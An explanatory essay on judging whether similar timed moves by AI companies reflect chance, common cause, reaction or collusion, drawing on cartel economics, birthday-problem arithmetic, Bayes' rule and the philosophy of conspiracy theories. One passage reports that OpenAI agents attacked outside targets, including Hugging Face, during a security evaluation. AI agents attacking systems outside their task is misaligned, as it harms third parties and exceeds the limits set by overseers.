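# Telling coordination from coincidence in the moves of AI companies and governments

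## Six explanations for moves that look connected

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that regulate them and buy from them, often make similar moves at nearly the same time. For example, two rivals might change a safety policy in the same week, or several governments might adopt nearly the same rule within a few months. The people responsible seldom explain the timing, so outsiders have to work out whether the moves were connected. Economists who study cartels, political scientists who study how laws spread and philosophers who study causation have all worked on versions of this problem, mostly without AI in mind.

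In an invented case, two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each give outside testers six weeks with a new model before releasing it. At nine one Tuesday morning in March, Alder announces that testers will now get three weeks. Birch announces the same change at three that afternoon. Each company's official account, meaning its own explanation for its move, is that testing has become more efficient. At least six explanations fit these events.

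| Explanation | What happened | Contact between the companies | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance coincidence | Each had its own reasons and its own calendar | None | Two internal histories that start at different times and never touch |
| Common cause | A new regulation took effect that week and both adapted to it | None | A shared deadline or event, visible outside both companies |
| Reaction | Birch saw Alder's announcement and followed | None, though Birch has to be watching | A delay long enough to respond, and messages inside Birch about Alder's move |
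| Tacit coordination | After years of matching each other, each counted on the other to cut at the usual spring review | None, but a long history of mutual observation | A pattern across many moves, with some penalty for stepping out of line |
| Open coordination | They settled on three weeks together and acknowledge it | Yes | A joint statement, a named forum, signatures |
| Secret agreement | They settled on three weeks together and conceal or deny it | Yes | Emails, calendar entries, shared drafts, perhaps a witness years later |

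The shared date is consistent with every explanation in the table, so it does little to distinguish between them. A trace helps only to the extent that it is more probable under one explanation than under another. The ratio of the two probabilities is called its likelihood ratio.

### When nobody needs to talk

Chance produces no direct evidence, so the case for it has to rest on a separate and sufficient reason for each date (Alder's budget year was ending, Birch's head of testing had just left) and a rough estimate of how often unrelated announcements fall on the same day.

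*The Common Cause Principle*, by Hofer-Szabó, quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's standard illustration of a common cause. If both lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a blown fuse rather than suppose that two bulbs happened to burn out together. A common cause has to come before its effects, so a regulation can explain what Alder and Birch did only if both knew of it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* warns that the principle that simultaneous correlated events must have a prior common cause does not appear to hold universally, and that philosophers disagree about when it does. A secret meeting would also count as a common cause in Reichenbach's broad sense, but the term is more useful if it covers only outside events and pressures, to which each company responds by itself.

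OpenAI published a governance framework to explain how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Any other developer under the same rules has the same reason to publish a similar framework at about the same time.

Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call this pattern "spurious diffusion" when it occurs among governments. A policy seems to spread from country to country, but each government is responding independently to similar pressures. They point out that this explanation assumes some problems have an inherently "rational" solution, because otherwise many actors would be unlikely to reach similar answers separately. They consider the assumption questionable but defensible. Outsiders can check whether the shared pressure would lead separate actors to the same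 specific answer. Pressure to release models faster could lead both Alder and Birch to shorten testing, but it would not by itself lead both to three weeks, although half of six is a fairly natural choice. If both had chosen seventeen days, a common cause would look much less likely, unless the regulation named that number.

The delay between two moves limits how much of the second can be a reaction to the first. Six hours is enough to publish an announcement that was already prepared, but hardly enough to devise a testing policy. So Birch may have decided on the cut months ago and reacted only in its timing. Similarly, in September 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) treats the timing as a sign of rivalry. Neither company could have built a model in an afternoon, so a same-day reaction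 could have affected only the hour of release and perhaps the price.

Companies sometimes say in advance how they would react to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research, an executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Companies can react to each other like this without communicating. *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005) calls the same thing among governments "uncoordinated interdependence".

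Tacit coordination is the hardest of the six to picture. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) write in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that it requires "no communication between the parties". Firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them.

In the simplest model in that report, two firms share a profit π in every period. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm puts on a euro in the next period compared with a euro now. A firm that sticks to the high price earns π/2 now, δπ/2 next period and so on, for a total of π/(2(1 − δ)). A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole π once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. Sticking to the high price therefore pays if δ is at least 1/2. With n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for three firms and 0.75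 for four, so firms with more rivals have to be more patient. Ivaldi and colleagues also list innovation among the conditions that make collusion harder, which counts against tacit coordination among AI developers, whose products go out of date within months.

One day's events can hardly show tacit coordination, because the evidence for it is a pattern of behavior over time. Tacit coordination may also explain the quiet before a move better than the move itself. Perhaps Alder and Birch had both wanted shorter testing for years and held back because a cut by either would have set off a race. In that case, they were coordinating while they both kept the long six-week testing period, and that coordination broke down on Tuesday. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets where firms can coordinate silently and of others where they would have to communicate.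 Where silent coordination would be very difficult, a long run of close matches is some evidence that people talked.

### When somebody does

Open coordination is easy for an outsider to identify because the actors supply the evidence themselves, such as their signatures on a joint statement. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

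Evidence of a secret agreement mostly stays inside the companies until a court or a former employee reveals it. From outside, Alder and Birch look just as they would under the other explanations. If we treat the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, no finding could ever count against the theory. The theory does make some predictions, though. Companies that wanted to hide an arrangement would have good reason to announce on different days, so a same-day announcement fits slightly less well, unless the point of the deal was that neither should take the criticism first.

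### Why "coordinated or not" is too coarse

A yes-or-no question groups chance, common cause and reaction together, although they lead to different expectations about what happens next. More examples often will not settle the matter, although the yes-or-no form suggests they will. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), the economist Charles Manski compares this difficulty to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Without some knowledge of optics, an observer cannot tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or an outside stimulus moves both, no matter how many people and mirrors they watch. Likewise, a longer list of same-day announcements will not separate reaction from common cause without some knowledge of how the companies make decisions.

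Several of these explanations often apply at once. Braun and Gilardi note that researchers commonly find that independent pressures and mutual influence both contributed to the same spread of policies. A good example occurred in the AI industry in September 2026.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown for two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. The attack looks like a common cause, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described how it rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Reaction and an offer of open coordination followed.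 According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement on the day the essay appeared.

Three days later, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The companies had therefore been in contact before the essay, and the replies of 12 September were not their first conversation. But joint work on safety is not yet an agreement about pace, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. A week after that came the duelling releases of cheaper models. The same two companies were cooperating on safety while fighting a price war, so the question of coordination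 has to be asked about a particular decision rather than a pair of companies.

### Coordinated, hidden, wrong

Public argument tends to conflate whether actors coordinated, whether they hid it and whether it was wrong. The word "conspiracy", which President Trump used about efforts to limit AI, implies coordination, secrecy and wrongdoing.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown pact. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they described an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and that they did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They claim illegal coordination without any secrecy. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the possibility that antitrust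 law might prevent even an openly proposed and verified pause.

Whether a move is legal does not settle whether it is wrong either. Nearly every country outlaws explicit cartels, as the OECD (2012) notes, but the law treats pure interdependence differently, even though customers may pay the same high price under both. What counts as an agreement is a legal question with its own tests. Alder and Birch could do harm by cutting their testing even if neither had heard of the other. A company can also be secretive on its own. If Birch copied Alder and then credited its own efficiency, its official account would be false even though the two had not coordinated.

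### False alarms and misses

An outsider can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is concluding that actors coordinated, or hid something, when they did not. A miss is taking coordination for coincidence, or accepting a false official account.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long testers will get next year. If a regulation drove both cuts, repeal might undo them. If Birch was following Alder, the forecaster should watch Alder. If the two had a deal, the cuts will last about as long as the deal does. A forecaster who sees a deal where there was none will wait for it to collapse. One who misses a real deal will double count the evidence, because two companies provide two pieces of evidence about testing if they separately concluded that three weeks is enough, but one at best if they agreed on the number together.

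A safety researcher who alleges a pact that does not exist loses credibility, and probably access to people at both companies. The allegation may also discourage useful cooperation. Lawfare has described how AI labs fear that working together on safety will bring antitrust scrutiny, although such work could significantly reduce catastrophic risks. A researcher who misses a real pact may keep treating Birch's standards as a check on Alder's after the two companies have agreed to lower both.

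With the same evidence, demanding more proof of coordination leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Someone who calls everything a coincidence will never raise a false alarm, but will miss every real case of coordination. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence.

### Why outsiders see so little

Better evidence is hard to get in AI. Employees and business partners sign confidentiality agreements, so the people who know why a company picked a date often aren't allowed to say. Governments can classify their contracts, which may hide a common cause that neither company is free to name. If an intelligence agency had asked both Alder and Birch to deliver models sooner, both would have cut testing without any agreement between them and would have had to give the public some other reason.

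Two companies may also change course because each has just seen an unreleased model do something alarming, while outsiders see only the response. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access, covering training processes as well as finished models, and calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of development. Such access would hardly be necessary if outsiders could already check what happens inside the companies.

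Few people make these decisions, too. Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the industry (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In such a small group, private contact is easy and has few witnesses. Only one person may know the innocent reason for a move.

Companies write their public statements partly for investors and courts. Amodei wrote in his essay that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Stan reports that the plaintiffs now cite the waiver question as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. Lawyers who read that will advise other executives to write less. Commercial boilerplate causes the opposite problem by creating similarities that mean very little. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying of its September price cuts that it was "passing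 these efficiency savings on to our customers", and OpenAI as saying of its own that it was "passing those savings directly onto users and customers". Companies have announced price cuts in roughly those words for decades.

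## How often chance alone makes events cluster

Outsiders usually watch many companies for many months and would notice if any two rivals announced something on the same day. A coincidence of this kind is therefore more likely than one between two particular companies on one particular day. The number of possible matches grows much faster than most people expect.

### The birthday problem, with companies

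With just 23 people in a room, two of them probably share a birthday. If they enter one at a time, the second person has a different birthday from the first with probability 364/365, the third differs from both with probability 363/365, and so on. For 23 people these fractions multiply to 0.493, so the probability of at least one match is 0.507. *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem* (DasGupta, 2005) gives 12% for ten people and 97% for fifty. The probability rises this quickly because any pair can match, and 23 people form 253 pairs.

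In a lecture hall of 85 people, it is practically certain that at least two share a birthday. The chance that anybody shares yours is only about 21%, according to *Lecture 5*, a set of course notes on coincidences. There are far fewer possible matches when one of the birthdays must be yours.

The odds also depend heavily on what counts as a match. DasGupta reports that 14 people are enough for a better-than-even chance of a match if birthdays on adjacent days count, while a birthday shared by three people takes 88. Finding two married couples who share both the husband's and the wife's birthday takes 431 couples. So each further feature that has to match makes a coincidence much rarer, as long as the features are independent.

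Now suppose that five AI companies each make 12 releases a year, and that every release falls on a random one of 250 working days, regardless of all the others. A given company then has a release on a given day with probability 1 − (249/250)¹², or about 0.047. The probability that two or more of the five do so is about 0.02, which comes to about 5 days a year. How surprising a match is depends on which matches would have counted:

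| What counts as a match | Probability under chance |
|---|---|
| Two named companies, on one day named in advance | 0.2% |
| Any three of the five, on the same day at least once in the year | 21% |
| Two named companies, on the same day at least once in the year | 44% |
| Two named companies, at most one working day apart at least once in the year | 82% |
| Any two of the five, on the same day at least once in the year | Over 99% |

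The companies behave the same way in every row. A year without any shared release day would happen by chance only about once in 400 years. The mathematics magazine Plus makes the general point that "the world would be more surprising if coincidences never occurred". If five rivals went a year without a shared release day, they were probably avoiding each other's dates, perhaps to get the headlines to themselves.

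None of the assumptions is quite true. Companies don't pick release days at random, and an uneven spread makes matches more likely. If all five companies released only from Tuesday to Thursday, the chance that a named pair would share a release day in a given year would rise from 44% to 62%, even if each company ignored the others' schedules. The number of releases matters even more. With six releases each, the pair would share a day in about 13% of years, and with 24 each, in about 90%.

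The actual number of releases a year depends on what counts as a release. From the start of July to 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched at least Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and then GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna together. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战* (2026) that OpenAI also cut prices on 30 July and again in August. Two launches each in twelve weeks is about nine a year, and at that rate the two companies would share a launch day in 28% of years. Counting OpenAI's price cuts as releases raises its rate to about 17 a year and the chance of a shared day to 46%. Twelve a year is therefore a reasonable round number, although a twelve-week sample that includes the same-day match is a poor basis for a yearly rate.

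### Why random dates bunch together

Random events cluster more than people tend to expect. If the 60 releases of the five companies were scattered at random over 50 working weeks, the average would be 1.2 a week. The number in any one week would roughly follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k events as e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the average. About 15 weeks would have no release, 18 would have one, 11 would have two, and six would have three or more. In one of those six weeks, a journalist could accurately write that the whole industry was moving at once, and during a run of empty weeks could write that it had gone quiet.

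During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German V-1 and V-2 flying bombs were landing in clusters, with more of them on the poorer parts of the city. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes how R. D. Clarke tested this after the war. Clarke divided a part of south London where 537 bombs had fallen into small squares and counted the bombs in each. The counts matched the Poisson distribution, so the bombs were no more clustered than chance would produce.

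The Germans were aiming at London, but Clarke's test could not have revealed that because every square lay inside the target. Similarly, if a price war pushes all AI companies to release more often throughout a year, the release dates within that year may still look random. A good fit to the Poisson distribution is evidence against clustering at the scale of the test, but it is little evidence for or against a common cause that acts on everything in the sample.

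Some clusters do have a cause. In 1854 the physician John Snow found that the victims of a cholera outbreak in Soho lived clustered around a water pump on Broad Street. He already suspected, correctly, that contaminated water spread the disease. Griffiths and Tenenbaum ask why similar observations can lead to a discovery in one case and a false belief in another. They argue that it depends on how plausible the proposed cause was before anyone saw the cluster.

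### Bayes' rule

An event can be improbable without being a coincidence. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, a New York lottery that draws three digits produced 9-1-1, and its managers investigated. The probability was 1 in 1,000, as Griffiths (2004) points out in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, but 7-2-3 was equally improbable, and nobody would have investigated that.

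Defining a coincidence as an event of an improbable kind has two problems. First, an improbable kind of event can be unremarkable. Four heads in a row seems more striking than two heads and two tails, and it is less likely. But getting exactly 15 heads in 23 flips would impress nobody, and it is less likely still (5.8%, against 6.3% for four heads in a row). Second, there is no obvious way to choose the kind. If four people at a party all have their birthday on 3 August, the event could be classed as four birthdays on the same day, in August, or in the second half of the year.

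Griffiths argues that what makes an event striking is a rival explanation under which it would have been more probable. The mathematics for comparing explanations is Bayes' rule. For evidence D and two hypotheses h₁ and h₀, it is

P(h₁|D) / P(h₀|D) = [P(D|h₁) / P(D|h₀)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₀)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how much more plausible h₁ was than h₀ before the evidence came in. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, or how much more plausible an observer should find h₁ than h₀ after seeing the evidence.

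Suppose a friend claims to control coins by thought, and the next eight flips all come up heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1/256. If the friend's power could give the coin any bias, with every bias equally plausible, every number of heads from zero to eight is equally probable, so the probability of eight heads is 1/9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 256/9, or about 28, in favor of the power. Suppose instead that a drug is meant to change the sex of rats, and the first eight pups born after treatment are male. The likelihood ratio is again about 28, but most people would believe in the drug's effect and not in the friend's power.

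Griffiths tested this on 101 Stanford undergraduates. Each result they saw came from 100 trials and had between 47 and 99 heads or male rats. Some students labeled each result "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence", while others rated how likely the power or the drug effect was. The students required much stronger evidence for psychic power than for the drug effect, treating 87 heads about the same as 63 male rats. From the labels, Griffiths estimated that the typical student gave the drug effect a prior probability of 0.23 and the psychic power one of 0.0004. With those priors, eight male rats out of eight make the drug effect about 89% probable, while eight heads out of eight make the psychic power about 1% probable.

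The estimates assume that the students weighed the results correctly, so the contrast between the two stories is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Still, the experiment supports the definition that Griffiths and Tenenbaum later published, in which a coincidence is an event that favors an alternative to what we currently believe, but perhaps not by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability. In 1989, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller defined a coincidence as a "surprising concurrence of events, perceived as meaningfully related" but without an apparent causal connection. The newer definition has the advantage of including a point at which a person should stop calling something a coincidence.

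Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people judge the strength of a coincidence rather well, and go wrong mainly by overestimating how plausible new causes are. If so, people who disagree about whether two companies colluded may still agree about how odd the timing was.

### The releases of 22 September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the afternoon of Tuesday 22 September, US time, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same afternoon. Both companies also called for a slowdown that month. The Chinese outlet TMTPost wrote that the two companies had acted as if by arrangement.

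Take three explanations, which are chance, reaction and secret agreement. At 12 releases a year, the probability that Anthropic would happen to release something on a given OpenAI release day is about 0.05. Suppose that the probability is 0.5 if one company was reacting to the other, and also 0.5 if they had secretly agreed on timing. Both of these figures are guesses. Multiply each prior by the probability of a same-day release, and then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%:

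| Explanation | Probability of a same-day release | Prior A | Posterior A | Prior B | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.05 | 80% | 29% | 80% | 29% |
| Reaction | 0.5 | 19% | 68% | 10% | 36% |
| Secret agreement | 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 36% |

Under both sets of priors, the probability that chance explains the match falls from 80% to 29%. People often mistake the 5% probability of a match given chance for the probability of chance given a match.

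The timing does not help distinguish reaction from agreement, because it is equally likely under either (a likelihood ratio of 1). An observer who thought reaction 19 times as probable as agreement beforehand should still think so afterwards, and one who thought them equally probable should still be undecided. The probability of a secret agreement rises by a factor of about 3.6 in both columns, so a person who already suspected one will feel that events have confirmed it, but the probability of reaction rises by the same factor. Choosing between the two columns requires evidence about how common secret agreements are, which the timing does not provide.

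Prices from the same day can help separate reaction, chance and agreement. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $10 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20. Rivals who react to each other often undercut each other, but partners in a price-fixing deal would have little reason to. Suppose the probability of OpenAI charging half of Anthropic's price was 0.4 under reaction, 0.2 under chance and 0.04 under agreement. Even the observer with the more suspicious priors would then assign about 67% to reaction, 27% to chance and 7% to agreement. The price gap would not be evidence against an agreement that covered only dates, though it is hard to see what either company would gain from one.

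The table also leaves out common causes, and Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations listed. Nolan mentions that both companies were under pressure from more cost-conscious business customers and from cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These pressures help explain why both companies cut prices in September, but not why they did so on the same Tuesday. OpenAI also tends to follow a flagship model with cheaper versions, and GPT-6 Astra had come out at the beginning of the month. If each company was certain to release a cheaper model on one of the last ten working days of September, the probability of a match by chance would be 0.1 instead of 0.05.

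A more serious problem is that the 0.05 applies to an observer who had picked out that OpenAI release before knowing what Anthropic would do, and nobody had. Most people heard about the timing because there was a match, and they would also have heard about a match on any other day of the year. For someone who had followed just these two companies all year, the relevant figure is the 44% probability of at least one match by chance, from the earlier table. If one company were reacting to the other half the time, at least one match in a year would be practically certain, so the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 2.3. With the first set of priors, the probabilities are then 64% for chance, 34% for reaction and 2% for secret agreement. For someone who would have been equally struck by a match between any two of the five companies, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so a match should hardly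 change their mind.

Counting the releases that didn't coincide recovers the lost information. If only one of OpenAI's 12 releases in a year fell on the same day as one of Anthropic's, that record would be more than 100 times as probable under chance as under a habit of matching half the time. Three matches out of 12 would favor the habit by about three to one. TMTPost calls same-day launches an old habit of OpenAI's, which would suggest that OpenAI was reacting if true, but it gives dates only for earlier price cuts. The companies may have coordinated only this once, but that theory should start with a lower prior because it assumes a single exception on the very day that caught our attention.

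### The outages of November 2026

Companies choose their release dates. Nobody chooses the date of an accidental outage, which makes a cluster of outages a different sort of problem. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, list seven that took place within seven days:

| Date | Organization | What went wrong, according to the organization or officials |
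|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A "latent defect" in a network fix, exposed during a server upgrade |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
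| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue with sign-ins |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified network that went offline during maintenance |

Conspiracy theories spread widely on social media even though the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. The companies also said they had no evidence of a link.

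Whether seven outages in a week is surprising depends on the base rate, which is how often such outages usually happen. If newsworthy outages are independent and average one a week, a week with seven or more should happen about once in 230 years. If they average three a week, it should happen nearly twice a year. Nobody keeps an agreed list of newsworthy outages, and the threshold for coverage probably dropped during the week. Trouble signing in to a hotel chain's app would hardly have made national news if the country's planes had not stopped flying four days earlier. The week was also counted from a Wednesday to a Tuesday because that was when the outages happened. Choosing the seven-day periods with the most outages will produce more bad weeks than the calculation allows for.

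Part of the cluster may have had a common cause. In October, AI had helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organizations everywhere were hurrying to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The NSA itself referred to "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account but less specific.

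The dates limit how many of the outages hurried patching can explain. Microsoft began deploying its faulty fix over the summer, so the October PHP alert cannot have prompted it. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, so it could have been a security patch for another flaw. On 17 November, US authorities also urged organizations to patch a newly found bug in Java, another widely used language, but that was too late to explain the failures at JPMorgan Chase or the aviation agency. Apple mentioned an update without saying whether it was related to security. Hurried patching therefore very likely explains one of the seven outages and might explain one or two more, and ordinary bad luck is enough to explain the rest. Hurried patching also raises the base rate of outages for everyone while it lasts.

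The week's outages did have something in common, so "no link" is true only in the sense that no attacker was behind them. A statistical test on the seven dates could not tell a shared cause from an attack, because patching that raises everyone's risk for a month can produce a cluster, and so can a hacker who strikes seven times in a week. Knowing why each system failed can settle the question, but almost all of that information came from the organizations that had failed.

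The list changed again a week later, when a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system. This was an attack rather than an accident, and it fell outside the original week, but it appeared in the same story as the outages, so people who already saw a pattern could easily add it to their list. They would have been less likely to record a week in which everything worked.

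### Patterns chosen after the fact

To calculate the probability of a match, we need to define what would have counted as one, and someone who has already seen the events can't do that without being influenced by them. On 22 September, OpenAI's input and output prices were both exactly half of Anthropic's. Because both companies charge five times as much for output as for input, a match on one price guarantees a match on the other. Both companies also favor round numbers, which makes simple ratios more likely. Identical prices or a ratio of exactly one third would have seemed just as meaningful, and we have no list of all the ratios that would have raised suspicion.

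Even a detailed match can be unremarkable if there were enough candidates. DasGupta considers a police sketch that specifies 14 physical features, with about 1.12 million possible combinations. If all combinations were equally common, which is unrealistic, almost everyone in a city of 8 million would have a look-alike. Someone who searches thousands of corporate announcements for similar sentences can likewise find close matches that arose by chance.

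Patterns noticed afterwards can still be informative. In another of Griffiths's experiments, students rated how big a coincidence various sets of birthdays were, and gave surprisingly high ratings to dates that were meant to be unrelated. When Griffiths asked 73 other students to explain their ratings, 23 said these dates were suspiciously evenly spaced. They were right, because the experimenters had taken each date from a different month. Eight random birthdays would all fall in different months only about 5% of the time.

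A pattern noticed afterwards can provide a hypothesis, which then needs new evidence. Griffiths gives the example of Edmond Halley, who noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart. Halley had found the pattern by looking through old records, and three observations are too few for any statistical test. But he proposed that they were a single comet and predicted that it would return around 1758. It came back in December of that year.

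Outsiders can sometimes test a suspected pattern within weeks, because AI companies announce some releases in advance. On 22 September, Anthropic said that two more models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, would follow "over the coming weeks". Anyone who suspected that OpenAI was timing its releases to coincide with Anthropic's could have written down that day a prediction that OpenAI would release something on the same day as each model. If the two models came out on separate days, both matches would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 25% if OpenAI matched half of Anthropic's releases. A failed prediction would also have been informative, as long as the person who made it kept a record of it.

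## Whether to presume a plot or trust the official account

The release dates of 22 September could not show whether the prior probability of a secret agreement should be 1% or 10%. Philosophers have argued over a version of that question since the 1990s in their work on conspiracy theories. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event that gives a significant part to a fairly small group acting in secret. Under this definition, a conspiracy theory can be true, as the accepted history of Watergate is. The claim that Alder and Birch, the two invented companies that cut their testing on the same Tuesday, had a secret agreement is also a conspiracy theory.

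### Reasons to presume against a plot

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", which explains social events by finding the people who wanted and planned them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper accepted that conspiracies occur, but thought that few succeed because few things turn out exactly as intended. In one of his examples, a man who has to sell his house in a small village lowers house prices there by putting it on the market, which is the result he least wants. Popper thought that most wars and depressions are likewise unintended results of people's actions.

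Safety testing could decline without anyone planning it. If each AI company trims its tests a little to avoid falling behind, they may all end up testing less than any of them wanted.

Keeley's argument is about what happens to a theory as time passes. His main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One popular theory holds that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had been watching the bombers, bungled a plan to catch them at the last moment, and then framed Timothy McVeigh to hide its failure. Keeley concedes that this is not completely implausible, since law-enforcement agencies had covered up their own incompetence before. The theory also explains what he calls errant data, which are facts that the official account leaves out or that seem to contradict it. Examples include early reports that the bureau had received a warning, and the fact that McVeigh drove away in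 a car with no license plates.

But the FBI and other agencies investigated, and neither they nor the press reported such a plot. To keep the theory, a believer has to suppose that these people joined the cover-up too. The theory then involves most of the government and the newspapers instead of a few embarrassed agents, and it becomes less believable with each group added. Keeley also thinks that someone in the bureau would have talked, if not to a reporter then to a lover or a relative. He gives no figures for how long secrets last, though, and his own list of popular conspiracy theories included one that the National Security Agency recorded all transatlantic communications. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that this theory exaggerated something real.

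Keeley does not fault conspiracy theories for being impossible to disprove. Physicists can demand falsifiable theories because neutrinos do not try to avoid detection. But Richard Nixon did try to mislead investigators, and they would have given up too early if they had strictly required falsifiability. So an outsider may reasonably suppose that some evidence is hidden, as long as somebody had the motive and the means to hide it. Keeley also points out that even a correct account will fail to fit some of the data, because witnesses misremember and early reports contain mistakes. A theory that fits all of the data is therefore probably explaining some events that did not happen.

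The British philosopher Quassim Cassam took a harder line in his 2019 book *Conspiracy Theories*. He accepts that people have good reason to believe in some conspiracies, but he capitalizes "Conspiracy Theories" to mark out a distinct kind, such as the claim that 9/11 was an inside job. He considers these theories speculative and amateurish, and thinks their main function is to spread political propaganda. That is a good reason to be wary of them, but it helps less when people disagree about whether a particular suspicion belongs in that category. A careful lawsuit and a viral post might both allege the same deal between Alder and Birch, and whether the deal happened doesn't depend on which of them alleges it.

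Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, predicts that the next major world event will give rise to conspiracy theories, whatever the event is. If that is right, the existence of a conspiracy theory about an event is almost no evidence that the theory is true. It would have appeared whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Reasons not to

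Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replies that Popper refuted a view no sane person holds, namely that every social event is the result of a successful conspiracy. This view can be false even if conspiracies are common. Nobody can stage a coup without conspiring, and some coups succeed. In 1688, for example, a group of English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, and the leading officers of King James II arranged in advance to desert him. The political order that followed lasted for centuries.

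Failed plots can matter too. The hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 brought about the collapse of the Soviet state they wanted to save. In 1948 Popper made the stronger claim that conspiracies are not very frequent and do not change the character of social life, but Pigden points out that he gave no argument for it. Popper was mainly concerned with what social scientists should try to explain, and his point about unintended consequences still holds despite Pigden's criticism. But we can't use it to choose a prior for Alder and Birch.

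Pigden also worries that a general presumption against conspiracy theories helps conspirators avoid scrutiny. In the *Spycatcher* trial of the 1980s, the British government tried to stop a former intelligence officer from publishing his memoirs in Australia. The opposing lawyer suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary, that the government had earlier let a "safely conservative writer" publish a spy scandal so that it would come out gently. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue. Pigden thinks the government probably did make such an arrangement, because otherwise its lawyers would have had to be spectacularly incompetent. In a later paper, *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, he argues that a policy of never believing conspiracy theories would be a political disaster.

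The philosopher M. R. X. Dentith has developed this position furthest. Dentith calls any explanation that cites a conspiracy a conspiracy theory, without assuming that it is foolish, and holds that each one must be judged on its own evidence. One advantage of this approach is that the official account must meet the same standard. The official account of the Oklahoma City bombing is itself a conspiracy theory in Keeley's sense, because it says that McVeigh and a few associates secretly planned it. Calling the rival account a conspiracy theory therefore did not distinguish it from the official one.

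### When the records are closed

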